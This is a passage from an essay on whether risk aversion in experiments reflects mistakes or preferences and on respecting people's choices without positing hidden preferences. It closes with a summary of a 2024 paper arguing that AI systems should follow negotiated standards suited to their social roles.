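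Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell sharply as people went through them. He also showed that participants who made no errors in the questions still displayed the pattern on average, and that about three-quarters of their mistakes in valuing mirrors were in the direction prospect theory predicts. The first point is fair, since someone who learns from an early error may understand the task perfectly afterwards. The other two don't rule out careless answers. Such answers distort averages, and nine-tenths of the amounts between $0 and $25 are above $2.50, so most random answers would also be errors in the predicted direction.

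Simpler questions with only two options should reduce the problem, because random choices push the result towards an even split. But experiments using them have produced conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose in nearly the same way for mirrors and lotteries. Simonsohn cites one by George Wu in which people treated mirrors and lotteries very differently.

Bernheim and colleagues studied related patterns in experiments with more than 4,000 people. In their main experiment, people chose between a sure amount and a gamble worth, on average, $1 more or $1 less. Someone indifferent to risk would take the sure amount half the time, but people took it 74 per cent of the time. They also filled in a table of the possible payments and their probabilities. Those who filled it in correctly chose the sure amount more often than those who made errors (75 against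 67 per cent), so this kind of misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution.

Bernheim and colleagues also used tasks without risk. When people understood that there was no risk, the patterns mostly disappeared from these tasks but remained in the gambles. This counts against the idea that caution in gambles is the same mistake people make in tasks without risk, although they didn't study loss aversion.

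They also found no reliable general test for mistakes. Comprehension checks missed many errors in the tasks without risk. Asking people how confident they felt didn't work well, because many were unsure only about whether a gamble would turn out badly.

Oprea's experiment therefore gives little reason to dismiss caution about risk as a mistake, though some of what economists have measured as preference is probably confusion. Even with the mirrors, we can identify mistakes only by assuming that people prefer more money to less, and we have no equally simple assumption for judging how much caution is too much in a real gamble.

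### Doing without hidden preferences

If we can't find a person's true preferences without assuming what they are like, we could ask her to reconsider her choices. Many people revise choices that conflict with rules they have accepted. A revised choice can carry authority because she made it with better information, enough time and no pressure to change her mind, even if it doesn't reveal a preference she had all along.

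People can reach different conclusions depending on the conditions in which they reflect. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements about what is rational can change after they hear an argument, and that the order of survey questions can affect what people say they value. Reflection is therefore a better guide for someone who can return to the question later than for someone who has to sign a contract today.

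Some critics of nudging want policy to support this kind of learning. Dold and colleagues describe Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman's view that people can discover what they want partly through experiments and mistakes. They add that people often find their own remedies for biases, such as asking for advice. Oliver favours education, help with avoiding costly errors, and rules against companies exploiting people's biases. Gigerenzer gives an example of why such rules may matter. After the 2008 financial crisis, Deutsche Bank's research arm published an article suggesting 17 cognitive biases as causes. In 2017 the bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion over its own illegal conduct and irresponsible lending.

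The woman with the desserts could decide for herself how to order. The restaurant might offer to take her dessert order early, and she could accept, refuse or try it for a month. Nobody would have to know whether she really wants dessert. But the offer wouldn't help someone who refuses it because of temptation, and a person may choose a strict arrangement that she later resents.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues take a more radical position about machines in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, and much research treats those values as preferences for a machine to learn and satisfy. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out what people's values mean to them and why they hold them. Some values may also be impossible to compare on a single scale. A person who can't rank a career against caring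 for a parent need not have a hidden score for each that would settle the matter. They add that a rational person need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. We already judge human professionals by standards suited to their roles. A good waiter brings what a customer orders, answers honestly if she asks how heavy the dessert is, and doesn't push it on her after she has said she is trying to stop eating dessert. He can do this without a theory of what she really wants. An AI assistant that took her orders could follow similar rules.

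Such standards still need interpretation. A waiter has to understand what a customer means by "Just a small piece", and an assistant that manages someone's savings has to ask how much risk that person can accept. People will also disagree about the standards, and those with little power may have little say in them. But a mistake about one person's aims does less damage if the machine's role limits how it may act on its guess.

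Ruth's sister could take the same approach to the call Ruth hasn't made to the doctor. Ruth may be putting it off out of dread, or she may want to leave their father in peace for another month, and the delay is consistent with either. Her sister can offer to make the call. If Ruth is relieved, dread is the more likely explanation, and if she objects, they can talk about why.
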